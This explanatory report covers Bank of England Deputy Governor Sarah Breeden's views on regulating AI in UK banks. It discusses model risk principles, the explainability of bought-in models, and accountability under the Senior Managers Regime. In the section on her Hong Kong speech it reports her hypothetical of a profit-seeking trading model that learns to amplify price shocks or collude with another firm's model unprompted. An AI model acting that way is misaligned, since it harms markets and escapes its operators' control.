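# Sarah Breeden on model risk management and accountability for AI in UK banks

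## Breeden's role, the 2022 consultation and her starting position

Sarah Breeden has been the Bank of England's Deputy Governor for Financial Stability since November 2023. British regulators expect banks that use artificial intelligence to follow the rules that already apply to them. Some of these rules deal with model risk, the risk of loss or bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. Others make named senior managers accountable for defined parts of the firm. Since taking office, Breeden has spoken publicly about whether these rules are enough for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and for systems that act with some independence. In 2024 she said they were enough for the time being, but that regulators had to keep asking whether that was still true.

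### What her office lets her decide

Breeden's term runs to 31 October 2028, according to the Bank of England's official biography, *Sarah Breeden*. She leads the Bank's work on financial stability, on payments innovation and fintech, and on the supervision of financial market infrastructure, such as payment systems and clearing houses. Banks are supervised by a different part of the Bank, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the safety and soundness of banks and insurers and has its own deputy governor as chief executive. Sam Woods held that post until the end of June 2026, and Katharine Braddick took over on 1 July, as the government had announced in *Braddick to take the helm at the UK’s banking watchdog* (2026). Breeden has worked in bank supervision herself, as executive director for the supervision of international banks and later of UK deposit takers.

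The Bank of England exercises its functions as the PRA through the Prudential Regulation Committee, which takes the PRA's most important decisions. The Bank's *Prudential Regulation Committee* lists twelve seats, one of which comes with Breeden's office, so she can vote on PRA rules but cannot make them alone.

She also sits on the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for risks to the financial system as a whole and has thirteen members and more reach. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee* page, it can give binding directions to the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and make recommendations that either regulator must carry out or publicly explain refusing. The FCA is a separate body that regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. Its chief executive sits on both committees with Breeden, but she holds no post at the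 FCA. She can therefore argue for a change to the FCA's own rules, or support one with a vote on the FPC, but her speeches do not bind banks.

### Technology-agnostic regulation

Breeden starts from an approach that the Bank of England calls technology-agnostic, in which rules set the outcome a firm must achieve, whatever technology it uses. For example, a bank that sets its capital by estimating how likely its borrowers are to default must hold enough capital whether the estimate comes from a simple statistical formula or a neural network. The bank is responsible for a poor estimate in either case.

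The fullest official statement in Breeden's name is a letter to two ministers dated 22 April 2024, which she signed with the then head of the PRA. Woods and Breeden (2024) explained that the Bank's core rules do not usually require or forbid particular technologies, but added that "technology-agnostic does not mean technology-blind". Where a technology brings its own risks, or firms struggle to see how an old rule applies to a new tool, the Bank may issue guidance or use other policy tools. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA had already described this approach in similar words in 2022, calling it "technology neutral", and had pointed to their existing guidance on cloud computing as an example of guidance on a specific technology.

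Breeden herself defended the approach six months after the letter, at a conference in Hong Kong on 31 October 2024. In *Engaging with the machine*, Breeden (2024) argued that it "future proofs" regulation, because regulators who concentrate on outcomes do not need perfect foresight about how technology will develop. Unlike a rule about neural networks, a rule about sound lending would not have needed rewriting once banks turned to large language models. However, each firm has to work out for itself how to comply when using a tool that regulators may never have imagined when they wrote the rule.

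### What the regulators asked in 2022, and what they heard

The regulators consulted the industry on AI before Breeden became deputy governor. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA jointly published the discussion paper *DP5/22* on 11 October 2022 and took comments until 10 February 2023. It followed the AI Public-Private Forum, a group of experts from finance, technology companies and universities, which had told the regulators that the private sector wanted them to have a role in the safe adoption of AI.

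The paper contained nineteen questions. A few were about whether regulators should define AI in their rulebooks, and others were about which benefits and risks should take priority. The largest group was about whether the rules covered the risks, where they needed clarifying or extending, and whether any of them hindered safe adoption.

The regulators also set out how AI might strain the rules in three areas: data, models and governance. A traditional financial model usually has fixed parameters, whereas an AI model can revise its own, sometimes continuously, and can be too complex for people to see how it reached a result. If such a model also takes decisions, there may be no human judgement involved at all. The Bank of England and its partners cautioned against treating all these problems as new, because some conventional models, including those banks use to calculate their regulatory capital,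 may be just as hard to explain.

Fifty-four organisations replied to the 2022 consultation. Industry bodies sent almost a quarter of the responses and banks another fifth. The regulators summarised the responses on 26 October 2023, six days before Breeden's term began, in the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), which the FCA issued as *FS23/6* (2023).

Most respondents did not want a definition of AI for the financial sector. They thought it would quickly become outdated, cover too much or too little, and tempt firms to label their systems to fall outside it. Most favoured technology-neutral rules based on principles and outcomes, because they thought many of the risks were not unique to AI. They wanted regulators to keep guidance up to date and coordinate better with one another, especially on data, where they found the rules fragmented. A majority named consumer protection as a priority.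 Respondents thought the PRA's model risk principles were broadly sufficient but needed clarification, notably for models built by other companies, and most opposed a new senior manager responsibility specific to AI. These last two matters are the closest to Breeden's later argument.

The statement contained no policy. The regulators wrote that it neither proposed any nor signalled what they were considering.

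The consultation has limits as evidence that existing rules suffice. The summary is anonymous and reports opinion as "most", "many" or "some", mostly without counts. Not everyone answered every question, and the regulators sorted the answers into themes. Many respondents would also have borne the cost of stricter rules. AFME, a trade association for banks in Europe's wholesale markets, urged the regulators to keep "the current outcomes-focused, technology-neutral approach", a reasonable view that also suits its members. However, the regulators saw no significant divergence between sectors, so the banks alone do not seem to have skewed the result.

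A further difficulty is that the regulators wrote their questions with an earlier generation of machine learning in mind. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, about seven weeks after the discussion paper came out. Some respondents still raised generative AI and its tendency to produce false statements.

Woods and Breeden nonetheless cited the exercise in their letter, telling ministers that the framework had "proven to be well equipped" to capture firms' use of AI and that the feedback confirmed this. The feedback supported that claim only in part, because most respondents to the question on data regulation thought parts of that regulation were insufficient to manage the risks of AI models. The letter also listed four areas where clarification might help: data management, model risk management, governance, and operational resilience together with third-party risk.

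### The Hong Kong speech

By October 2024 Breeden was more willing to discuss how AI might not fit existing rules. In Hong Kong she described five features that together make AI models deserve particular attention, and linked most of them to a step a bank might take.

AI models can keep updating as they learn from new data, so their behaviour can drift from what their designers intended. Breeden gave the example of a trading model designed to make money. It might learn that amplifying a shock to market prices or colluding with another firm's model is profitable, even though nobody told it to do either.

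AI models can also be hard to explain. Suppose a model classifies sub-prime mortgages, loans to borrowers with weak credit, as low-risk. The bank needs to know whether the model has made a mistake or found a real pattern that conventional analysis missed, which is hard to tell if nobody can explain the result. The example was pointed, because losses on sub-prime mortgages helped set off the financial crisis of 2007–08.

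Breeden was also concerned about the breadth of training data. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, learn from huge datasets drawn from many sources. Low-quality or biased data could build errors into a model, she warned, and at such a scale a firm would struggle to tell whether this had happened. She gave no specific banking example.

Her fourth point was that many banks may come to depend on the same foundation models, which are so expensive to build that a few companies are likely to dominate the market. Breeden cited a Bank and FCA survey of nearly 120 firms, in which the three largest providers supplied 44% of the third-party models in use, up from 18% in 2022. A fault in one widely used model, or in the cloud service it runs on, could hit many institutions at once. Banks whose models are built on the same foundation model might also react to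 a market shock in the same way and make it worse.

The last feature is autonomy. A bank could let a model take decisions that no senior manager properly understands or directly answers for. Breeden conceded that people's reasoning can be opaque too, but said a person can be held to account. She reported that 55% of AI uses in the survey involved some automated decision-making, roughly half of them with some human intervention and half with none.

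The Bank of England published the full results three weeks later in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), and they did not support that last figure. According to Global Relay's *Three out of four UK financial services firms now using AI*, the 55% stood but only 2% of uses were fully automated, whereas Breeden's even split would have implied more than a quarter. The accountability problem she described does not depend on the number, but decisions with no person involved, the pure form of that problem, were rare in 2024.

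Breeden concluded that the Bank did not yet need to change its approach, either in its rules for individual firms or in its measures for the system as a whole. She reasoned that firms had been cautious and that the most common uses of AI were fairly harmless to financial stability. 41% of firms used AI to improve internal processes and 26% to support customers, while 16% used it to assess credit risk, 11% for algorithmic trading and 4% to manage capital. According to Global Relay's account of the published survey, firms rated 62% of their uses as of low importance.

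She also took comfort from the 2022 consultation, in which many respondents had seen no regulatory barriers to safe adoption. This is weaker support than it sounds, because it shows that the rules did not hold those respondents back, but not that the rules were enough to catch a model going wrong. The low-risk uses of 2024 had hardly tested that.

### Can the approach survive the five features?

Lawyers who read the speech noticed a tension between her list and her conclusion. The law firm Goodwin told clients that "blind adherence to a principle of tech agnosticism is open to question", given the growing attention to what makes AI special. Slaughter and May's *New winds blowing* (2024) went a little further, describing a departure from the approach as clearly at least "in contemplation".

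Neither firm explained the objection in detail, but most of it can be inferred from Breeden's own list. A rule about outcomes works if the bank can tell whether it is achieving the outcome and someone is accountable when it is not. A model that keeps changing may pass its checks in January and fail them in June. Poor explainability makes the failure harder to spot, and when a model acts autonomously, there may be nobody who took the decision. Dependence on common models is a different problem, because the system could be fragile even if every bank satisfied every rule that applies to it. Breeden made this point in Hong Kong, and it is why she treated system-wide measures separately from the supervision of individual firms.

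The objection is fairly narrow, though. Goodwin's lawyers thought it too early to say whether AI creates materially new risks in finance or mainly amplifies old ones, and they wanted regulators to use and develop existing standards where possible. The technology-agnostic approach, as the Bank defines it, already allows guidance on a particular technology. Any disagreement is about whether guidance on existing rules will be enough or some of those rules must change.

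Breeden had raised that question in the speech, before either firm wrote. She said regulators had not built the existing frameworks for autonomous, evolving models that might take decisions, and had to keep asking whether they could still rely on those frameworks. Her view might change if firms began to use AI in a material way for trading or core risk assessment. The Bank might then have to consider requirements on the companies that build the models, most of which are outside its reach. She also warned against waiting too long, because risks are hard to deal with once a technology is in use everywhere. Her footnote to that warning cites a newspaper article about Londoners' opposition to a ban on Uber.

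Breeden set no threshold for "material" and no date for when "not yet" would lapse. She instead proposed further inquiry through a consortium of firms and AI experts to advise the Bank, and an FPC assessment, due in early 2025, of AI's implications for financial stability. By June 2026 her tone was more urgent. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, told a central bankers' conference in Sintra to prepare for further technology surprises. Constantin (2026), in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, reported her view that autonomous trading agents may require new regulation.

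## Whether the model risk principles let banks understand and constrain AI

In Hong Kong, Breeden asked whether regulators could go on relying on existing frameworks, and she raised model risk first. She wanted to know whether firms could understand what their AI models were doing as the models evolved, and constrain them where necessary. For most large UK banks, the relevant framework is SS1/23, a supervisory statement in which the PRA sets out five principles for managing model risk. It gives a bank plenty of ways to constrain a model but much less help in understanding one that another company built.

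### What SS1/23 covers

The PRA published its statement *Model risk management principles for banks* on 17 May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It applies to UK-incorporated banks, building societies and the largest investment firms, but only if they have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It does not apply to UK branches of foreign banks, credit unions or insurers.

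The PRA originally proposed to cover all banks. *PS6/23* (2023), its response to the consultation on the principles, says the PRA narrowed the scope because it had not yet settled which small firms would qualify for a simpler regime. Firms outside the scope must still manage the risks of their models, but the detailed expectations do not apply to them.

That exclusion may matter more for AI than for older kinds of model. Breeden co-chairs the AI Consortium, the group of firms and experts she announced in Hong Kong. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members had the impression that smaller firms were less willing to build their own models and more comfortable relying on other companies' products. If they are right, some of the banks that depend most on bought-in AI are outside SS1/23.

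The PRA defines a model as a quantitative method, system or approach that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn input data into output. The output can be qualitative, so a language model that writes a paragraph about a borrower counts as a model. Several banks pointed out that the definition was broader than the American one, and the PRA replied that it wanted to include AI whose output is not a number, such as a system that recommends products to customers.

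The PRA clearly had AI in mind, although its statement never names it. The web page that introduces the statement, the PRA's *SS1/23* (2023), mentions AI once, in a line about managing its risks so far as they apply to models generally. Under the statement, banks that use new technologies may need to consider how explainable a model is, and a separate provision covers "dynamic" models, which change on their own in response to new inputs. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) told the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee that such factors were included deliberately.

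### A bought-in model under the five principles

In a hypothetical case, a bank buys access to a general-purpose language model and uses it to summarise the accounts of small businesses that apply for loans. A credit officer reads each summary and decides whether to lend. The supplier runs the model on its own servers, keeps the training data and design secret, and occasionally replaces the model with a newer version.

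To identify and classify the model, the bank must enter it in an inventory and assign it a tier based on how much depends on it and how complex it is. The tier determines how rigorously the bank tests and monitors the model. The bank can work out the tier on its own, and the summariser would probably rank high because it affects many lending decisions, reads unstructured text and is hard to explain.

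The inventory should also record the conditions under which the bank expects the model to perform acceptably. For an ordinary credit model, these depend on the data used to estimate it. For this model, the bank may not know whether the training data included the accounts of small British companies.

It is also unclear what the bank should list. The system includes the supplier's model, the bank's standing instructions to it (the prompt) and perhaps a retrieval layer, which finds documents for the model to read. Members of the AI Consortium discussed how SS1/23 applies to these components, but the minutes record no answer. If the prompt is part of the model, rewording it is a model change, which requires testing if it is material.

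Under the governance principle, the board decides how much model risk the bank will accept, and a named senior manager takes charge of the framework. Buying a model from a supplier does not reduce the board's responsibility. The bank should satisfy itself that the model was validated to the bank's own standards, verify that the supplier's data and assumptions are relevant, and monitor how the model performs on the bank's own cases. The bank can monitor performance, but it cannot verify data it has never seen, and it can judge the validation only from what the supplier discloses.

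**Development, implementation and use.** A bank that builds its own model would have to show that the development data were suitable, representative and free of inappropriate bias, and document the model well enough for an outside expert to understand it and replicate its results. Banks told the PRA that they could not always do this for products they buy. The PRA agreed that suppliers have no obligation to disclose proprietary information, and settled for documentation detailed enough for the bank to validate its own use of the model. This concession was realistic, but it leaves the bank responsible for a model whose supplier can withhold evidence about how it was developed.

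The bank must also test material changes by comparing the model's output before and after. The PRA was concerned that small recalibrations, each harmless, could add up to a large change that nobody had tested. Breeden similarly worried about models evolving "beneath their feet". The summariser in the example changes whenever the supplier replaces it, though it does not learn from the bank's applicants. The bank can only retest in time if it knows a new version is coming. Consortium members said that suppliers often make changes at short notice and that firms may have little control over them. A bank could negotiate a notice period, but SS1/23 does not oblige the supplier to agree to one.

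**Independent validation** requires people with no stake in the model's approval to challenge it. They could take several hundred past applications, ask experienced credit officers to summarise the accounts, and count how often the model misses something important, such as an overdue debt. This would be a good test, and the bank could run it without the supplier's help. But the validators should also assess whether the model is conceptually sound and whether its development data were relevant and complete, which they cannot do without information from the supplier.

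**Mitigants.** If the model performs badly, the bank can restrict it to small loans, have credit officers read the accounts as well, or stop using it, all without the supplier's help. When a bank knows that a model underestimates defaults, it can also add a margin to the result. This standard remedy works less well for written output, because there is no obvious margin to add when a paragraph leaves out a debt.

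The bank in this example can therefore constrain the model without understanding it, but only after noticing that something is wrong. The less it knows about the model, the more it depends on testing and monitoring to detect problems.

### Explainability and data standards

Breeden said in 2024 that regulators still had to work out what explainability means for generative AI and what controls they should expect. The PRA's SS1/23 defines explainability as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, and lists it among the factors that may make a model more complex. A model that is hard to explain should therefore get more scrutiny, but the PRA sets no minimum level of explainability.

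The PRA discussed the problem with chief risk officers from 21 firms in two sessions, on 20 and 22 October 2025 (PRA, 2025). In its slides for the sessions, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), the PRA warned that the techniques banks commonly use to explain models were likely to mislead them.

Techniques such as SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. They assume that the inputs are unrelated, which is rarely true of real data. A borrower's income and the value of their house, for example, tend to rise together. The PRA's researchers compared the techniques' rankings of inputs with the true order of importance, and in one case an input that should have ranked 35th ranked second. A bank using these techniques could therefore be wrong about why its model rejected an applicant.

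These techniques are best suited to a fixed list of inputs. A language model reading a set of accounts has no such list, so it is even less clear what would count as a good explanation. A Consortium workshop is trying to define one. Its members have distinguished explaining a system's overall behaviour, which a validator would want, from explaining a single output, which matters more to a rejected applicant. One member suggested that language models offer some traceability because people can follow their reasoning. This would help the bank only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, which the bank would also have to test.

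Breeden asked whether regulators could do more to ensure that firms train models on high-quality, unbiased data. She also wanted firms to be able to trace, to a reasonable degree, how changes in that data affect a model's behaviour, and to know when the model relies heavily on one part of the data. A bank can attempt all of this for a fraud detector it trains itself, but not for a language model it rents, because the supplier holds the data. SS1/23 already contains demanding expectations about data, so tightening them would not much help a bank that rents its model. That bank would gain more from a common standard for suppliers that someone could check on its behalf. Respondents to the 2022 consultation had complained of a lack of clear, widely applicable standards for AI training data.

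### What firms say they understand

The Bank and the FCA survey financial firms' use of AI every two years. Tech Monitor reported that in the 2024 survey, 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used and 46% said they partially understood it. Understanding was weakest in firms relying on other companies' systems, it added. Breeden called the 34% figure striking. She did not expect it to be 100% for such a new technology, but she wanted managers and boards to oversee AI more rigorously as it moved into credit assessment, capital management and trading.

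The Bank of England and the FCA published their next survey on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024. Their share of the systems that firms considered highly material rose from 35% to 53%.

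The regulators cautioned that the survey's respondents and scope had changed, which limits direct comparisons between years. Some of the 18-point rise may come from a different mix of firms. Even so, more than half of the systems that mattered most to these firms came from outside the firms.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), reported that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of the bought-in AI systems that mattered most to them, and that 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances. The 24% figure supports Breeden's concern, though it does not show that understanding has fallen since 2024, because the survey then asked about a firm's AI as a whole.

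The figures depend on firms' judgements of their own knowledge, and firms may know less than they claimed. The 81% also does not show that banks are ignoring SS1/23, because the sample included insurers and other firms to which it does not apply, and because a bank can use a supplier's assurances as part of its own checks. A bank that relied on those assurances alone would fall short. Some firms seem aware of the danger, as 34% named limited transparency as a constraint on their use of third-party AI.

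### Can validation keep up?

The Bank of England held three roundtables in late 2025, one with challenger banks and larger UK-focused banks, one with global banks and one with insurers. According to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants called SS1/23 pragmatic and thought it helped them adopt AI responsibly. Most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. Like the 2022 consultation, this feedback mainly shows that the rules do not hinder firms.

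Several participants said that their traditional approach to validation would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread. Validators have usually tried to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, which participants considered untenable for increasingly complex AI. They wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring what the whole system does, and on guardrails to limit it.

SS1/23 leaves room for much of this because it already requires outcome testing and monitoring, which are a sensible response to a model whose inner workings the bank cannot see. However, the PRA had found weaknesses in both areas. In its October slides, it noted that firms often test models on clean data and then use them in messier conditions, which makes the test results too optimistic. It also thought firms were not monitoring AI models often enough, and that six-monthly checks on a dynamic model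 might be too infrequent to show whether it was still within the bank's limits. Because performance could collapse suddenly, the PRA suggested having an approved fallback model ready and, in extreme cases, a kill switch.

The PRA also found more basic failings. In some cases, a bank's policy classed all AI models as at least medium complexity while its inventory listed some as low, so those models would get less scrutiny than the bank had decided they needed. The consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) held its own roundtable that month with heads of model risk from ten banks and building societies, and likewise reported gaps in inventories, monitoring and validation.

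The 2026 survey suggests that these gaps had not closed a year later. According to DIGIT, 94% of firms that completed the full questionnaire had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. If banks give up on understanding how a model works internally, they need to monitor its behaviour much better than this.

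### Rules for the companies that build the models

Regulators expect a bank to ensure that a model it buys meets the same standards for model and data risk as one it develops itself. Breeden acknowledged that this might be hard for the most complex foundation models, unless the bank could see how a model was designed and had the skills to examine it. She therefore raised the possibility of imposing requirements on model providers.

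Breeden did not say what those requirements would be. Going by the example, the most useful would be disclosure about training data, access for independent testers and advance notice of updates. She raised, in general terms, the difficulty that the same models serve the whole economy, so special demands from finance would have to fit with what other industries expect.

The UK Treasury can already designate a company as a critical third party if many financial firms depend on its services and could not easily replace them. The financial regulators then oversee those services directly. Breeden explained that this regime deals with failure or disruption at a critical supplier. It exists to prevent events such as a two-day server outage that leaves dozens of banks without the summariser. Banks would still have to find problems with the model's quality themselves, such as an update that made the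 summaries leave out overdue debts while the service ran without interruption.

The Treasury has been slow to use the power. The Treasury Committee urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. In her reply of 1 April 2026, Breeden confirmed that the Treasury had not yet designated any and that officials were gathering evidence for a decision. Designation would make a large AI provider's service more dependable, but would not by itself help a bank understand how the model works.

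Several participants in the Bank's roundtables suggested a milder alternative to direct regulation, in which the Bank would bring financial and technology companies together to agree minimum standards for AI suppliers. Others expected the market to produce such standards eventually, with some drawbacks in the meantime. An industry taskforce that the Bank supports has already published a framework for dividing responsibility for security between AI suppliers and financial firms. Nothing similar yet covers training data or model design.

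### The promised work on SS1/23

Breeden also promised the committee that the Bank would build on the model risk principles during 2026, drawing on good practice it had seen at firms. Participants in the roundtables had asked for this kind of help. The PRA amended SS1/23 that April and made a related change, but neither deals with AI. The PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) changed only a paragraph of SS1/23 about firms seeking approval for their capital models. The related change, explained in the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026), requires banks with such approval to assess their stress-testing models against SS1/23 as well.

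The FCA's *AI in financial services*, published in October 2026, gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement, based partly on its supervision of firms. It is unclear whether the PRA has published an equivalent for SS1/23. In *The Bank of England and PRA set out plans for safe AI*, the law firm TLT advised firms to watch for the AI Consortium's report, due in 2026, as a possible sign of where regulators were heading. Under the Consortium's terms of reference, however, its work does not indicate future policy.

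## Who answers for AI under the Senior Managers Regime

A bank remains responsible for an AI model even if it cannot see how the model works. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (the Senior Managers Regime) makes individual managers answer for the model as well, so regulators almost always have a person to hold responsible. It is much less clear what that person must do to avoid blame when an opaque system goes wrong. Breeden has described this problem but has not committed to a solution.

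### How the regime assigns blame

The regime has applied to banks since 2016. According to the Bank of England, a bank must give its senior managers certain "prescribed responsibilities", which the PRA lists in its rulebook. One of these responsibilities is making sure that the bank follows the PRA's outsourcing rules. Senior managers need the regulators' approval, and a written statement of responsibilities sets out what each is accountable for.

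If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can look for the manager whose statement covers that part of the business. Under the duty of responsibility, that manager can be personally liable for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach, according to FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*. The regulator has to prove the failure, so a manager who took reasonable steps is not liable just because something went wrong. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says senior managers can also be liable under the conduct rules. These require them to take reasonable steps to keep their business under effective control and compliant with regulation.

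No prescribed responsibility covers AI by name. DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update* reports the FCA's view that at larger firms the chief operations function and the risk function are responsible for AI, as they are for other technology. Managers who run a business area also answer for the AI used in it. Under the PRA's SS1/23, a senior manager is in charge of the model risk framework.

Several people could therefore be responsible for the language model that summarises small businesses' accounts. Suppose it starts leaving out overdue debts, and the bank lends to companies that cannot repay. The head of business lending answers for the loans, the chief operations officer for the system, and the chief risk officer for the controls. Another manager may answer for the contract with the supplier. Addleshaw Goddard's lawyers consider working out who is responsible to be one of the first difficulties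 in applying the regime to AI. Regulators would then have to judge each manager's conduct separately. They might ask the head of lending why nobody compared the summaries with the accounts, and the chief operations officer why nobody tested the supplier's latest version.

### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

The PRA has already applied the reasonable steps test to a technology failure. In April 2018 TSB moved its IT services to a new platform, and its online, telephone and mobile banking had serious problems. Five years later the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) gives the penalty as £116,600, reduced to £81,620 because Abarca settled early. Stephenson Harwood's *First SMCR enforcement decision for failure to take "reasonable steps"* (2023) identifies it as the first such decision under the regime.

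Abarca was responsible for TSB's compliance with the PRA's outsourcing rules, and TSB had given much of the work to SABIS, an IT company in the same banking group. The Stack quotes the PRA's finding that, eight weeks before the migration, TSB had still not ensured that SABIS's system for managing suppliers was fully developed and complied with the group's outsourcing policy. The two companies had tried to fix this but had not fully done so when the migration went ahead. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's summary (2023), Abarca's breach was failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed and supervised its outsourcing properly.

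A manager can therefore breach the rules without writing or choosing faulty software. By the same reasoning, a manager who let an AI supplier replace an important model without arranging a new test could also breach them. The comparison is limited, because TSB's missing controls were visible before the migration, whereas a language model may fail in a way that nobody thought to test, and its supplier may refuse to disclose how it works. Abarca also settled, so no tribunal decided whether the PRA's interpretation of reasonable steps was right.

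### Decisions that no manager understands

Breeden pointed out in Hong Kong that regulators can hold a person accountable for an opaque decision, but a model might take decisions that no senior manager understands or answers for. A bank can question a loan officer about a strange decision, and retrain or dismiss them if the answer is poor. It can withdraw a model, but the model bears no responsibility for what it did.

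The Senior Managers Regime largely settles who is accountable, because the head of lending answers for the loans whether a person or a model approves them. Making sure that someone understands each decision is harder. No head of lending knows the reasons for every loan, but they can ask the officer who made it. If nobody can explain a model's output, regulators have to decide whether the manager should have used the model at all, or should have limited it more tightly.

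A lenient regulator might conclude that any sensible manager would have missed the fault. The bank would still be responsible, but no individual would be, which weakens the regime's main incentive. A strict regulator might punish managers for faults they had no realistic way of finding. HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports complaints that holding managers accountable for AI they do not fully understand is unduly burdensome. The FCA disagrees and thinks it reasonable to expect senior managers to understand the AI, but that does not settle how much they need to understand.

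Breeden wanted boards to challenge AI more rigorously because of how firms planned to use it. In the 2024 survey, 19% of firms planned to start using AI within three years to assess credit risk, 10% to manage capital and 9% for algorithmic trading.

Breeden did not say what stronger challenge would involve. A board can ask what result would make management switch off a neural network, and who has the authority to do so, without understanding how the network works. If management cannot answer, the board has a good reason to delay the project.

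### Guidance or a dedicated AI responsibility

The 2022 discussion paper raised two possible remedies. One was practical guidance on what reasonable steps mean for AI, which most respondents wanted. Breeden gave a reason for such guidance when she said the existing guidance dated from before autonomous decision-making technology was widespread.

With guidance, managers would know the standard before something goes wrong. Without it, they must learn the standard from enforcement, which is slow. The Abarca decision came seven years after the regime began. But guidance on AI could quickly become outdated, and managers might follow it mechanically even where their own system needs different checks. Respondents seem to have seen the risk of outdated guidance, as Breeden told the Treasury Committee in 2026 that they had suggested "live guidance or best practice" because AI's capabilities were changing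 so fast.

The other remedy was a specific senior manager responsibility for AI, which Breeden said was meant to create an incentive for meaningful accountability. The TSB case gives this idea some support. Outsourcing was a prescribed responsibility, so the PRA had a designated person to question when TSB's arrangements fell short. A manager with the same responsibility for AI would have a strong reason to find out what AI the bank was using and whether any of it was not being overseen by anyone.

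Most respondents were wary, with good reason. AI that helps to decide loans is part of lending. A manager responsible for AI might have to answer for bad loans without controlling the bank's credit policy, and the head of lending might come to see the model as someone else's responsibility. The regulators would also have to define AI, which most respondents had opposed. Outsourcing is easier to identify because it involves a supplier and a contract.

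Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* describes another option from the consultation, which was to add AI to existing senior managers' statements of responsibilities. This seems to fit the lending example better. The head of lending would keep responsibility for the loans, and each manager would know in advance which part of the system they were responsible for. However, they would still need guidance on how much checking was enough.

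Breeden did not choose between these remedies. She reported the support for guidance but did not promise any. She also noted the opposition to a dedicated responsibility, and said regulators should keep examining how to improve AI governance, including where a person should stay involved in decisions.

### Who was accountable in 2024

Most firms using AI had already made someone accountable for it without a new rule requiring them to. In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 84% of firms using AI had at least one person accountable for their AI framework, meaning their overall arrangements for governing AI. Of the firms using or planning to use AI, 72% made executive leadership accountable for individual uses of AI and their outputs.

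Alongside executives or instead of them, 64% of firms named developers and data science teams as accountable for AI, and 57% named the business staff who used the systems. Most firms reported three or more accountable people or bodies.

The 84% figure is encouraging, but the person responsible for an AI framework may not be a senior manager under the regime. Data scientists usually are not senior managers, so the duty of responsibility does not apply to them. UK banks made up 50 of the survey's 118 respondents, and the rest were insurers, payment firms and others.

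Splitting accountability can be sensible because developers are best placed to answer for how a model was built, and executives for the decision to use it. But with three or more parties involved, each may assume another is checking the output. Naming an accountable person is also easier than making sure they understand the system.

### The Treasury Committee and "wait and see"

Parliament's Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) on 20 January. According to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026), the committee found that regulators were not doing enough to stop AI from harming consumers or destabilising markets, and urged them to abandon a "wait and see" approach.

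The committee recommended that the FCA publish guidance on senior managers by the end of 2026. Reuters described this as guidance on how much managers need to understand the systems they oversee. A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI* described it as guidance on the level of assurance expected from managers under the regime when AI causes harm. These are not quite the same, because a manager could have good evidence from tests that a model works without understanding why it does. If regulators accept such evidence as enough, managers can use more opaque models than they could if they had to understand them.

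The committee can press regulators but cannot impose legal obligations, as the law firm HFW pointed out. Davidson (2026), in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*, reported eight days later that legal experts also wanted the FCA to close gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failings.

Breeden replied for the Bank on 1 April and rejected the "wait and see" label. She cited the model risk principles, the PRA's decision to make AI adoption a supervisory priority for 2026, and the FPC's request for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. She responded to the committee's call for AI stress tests by saying the Bank was analysing scenarios for AI's effect on the economy and markets, and working to include AI in cyber and operational tests. She said it was also working with foreign counterparts to simulate whether AI trading agents might all move in the same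 direction. She also responded to the recommendation on critical third parties.

Her reply shows that the Bank had been active, but much of its work was monitoring, research and discussion, which does not fully answer a complaint about delay. Breeden's argument for holding back was that the evidence suggested financial firms had not yet adopted generative AI or agents in ways that would threaten the whole financial system, although she warned that the risks could grow quickly.

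The letter does not mention senior managers. The committee had addressed its recommendation about them to the FCA, which partly excuses the omission. But the PRA also enforces the regime against bank managers, so the Bank's view of what counts as reasonable steps would have been useful.

### What the FCA has clarified since

The FCA did not plan to write new rules. In June 2026, FOW (2026) quoted the FCA's promise to rely on existing frameworks, including the Senior Managers Regime, and to publish examples of good and poor practice later that year.

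Before that paper came out, the FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review that its board had commissioned from Sheldon Mills, an outgoing official. Mills drew on 140 written submissions and reported that no firm wanted to change the regime's model of accountability. He thought the model worked well when AI assisted people or made recommendations and a person made the decision. He thought it would be harder to apply when AI prepared an action for a person to authorise, and hardest when AI acted by itself while a person monitored the results.

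The review describes accountability at that last stage as still clear but harder to exercise. It also warns that, without guidance, regulators may struggle to identify who was responsible in practice. Both can be true because a statement of responsibilities may name a manager who had little control over what the system did.

Mills also gave a reason to keep personal accountability as AI spreads. Firms racing to adopt AI might come to treat fines as a cost of doing business, but the threat to individual managers could still restrain them. He thought the managers' position might become easier, because newer kinds of model may be less opaque and better assurance tools could help managers check systems before and after launch.

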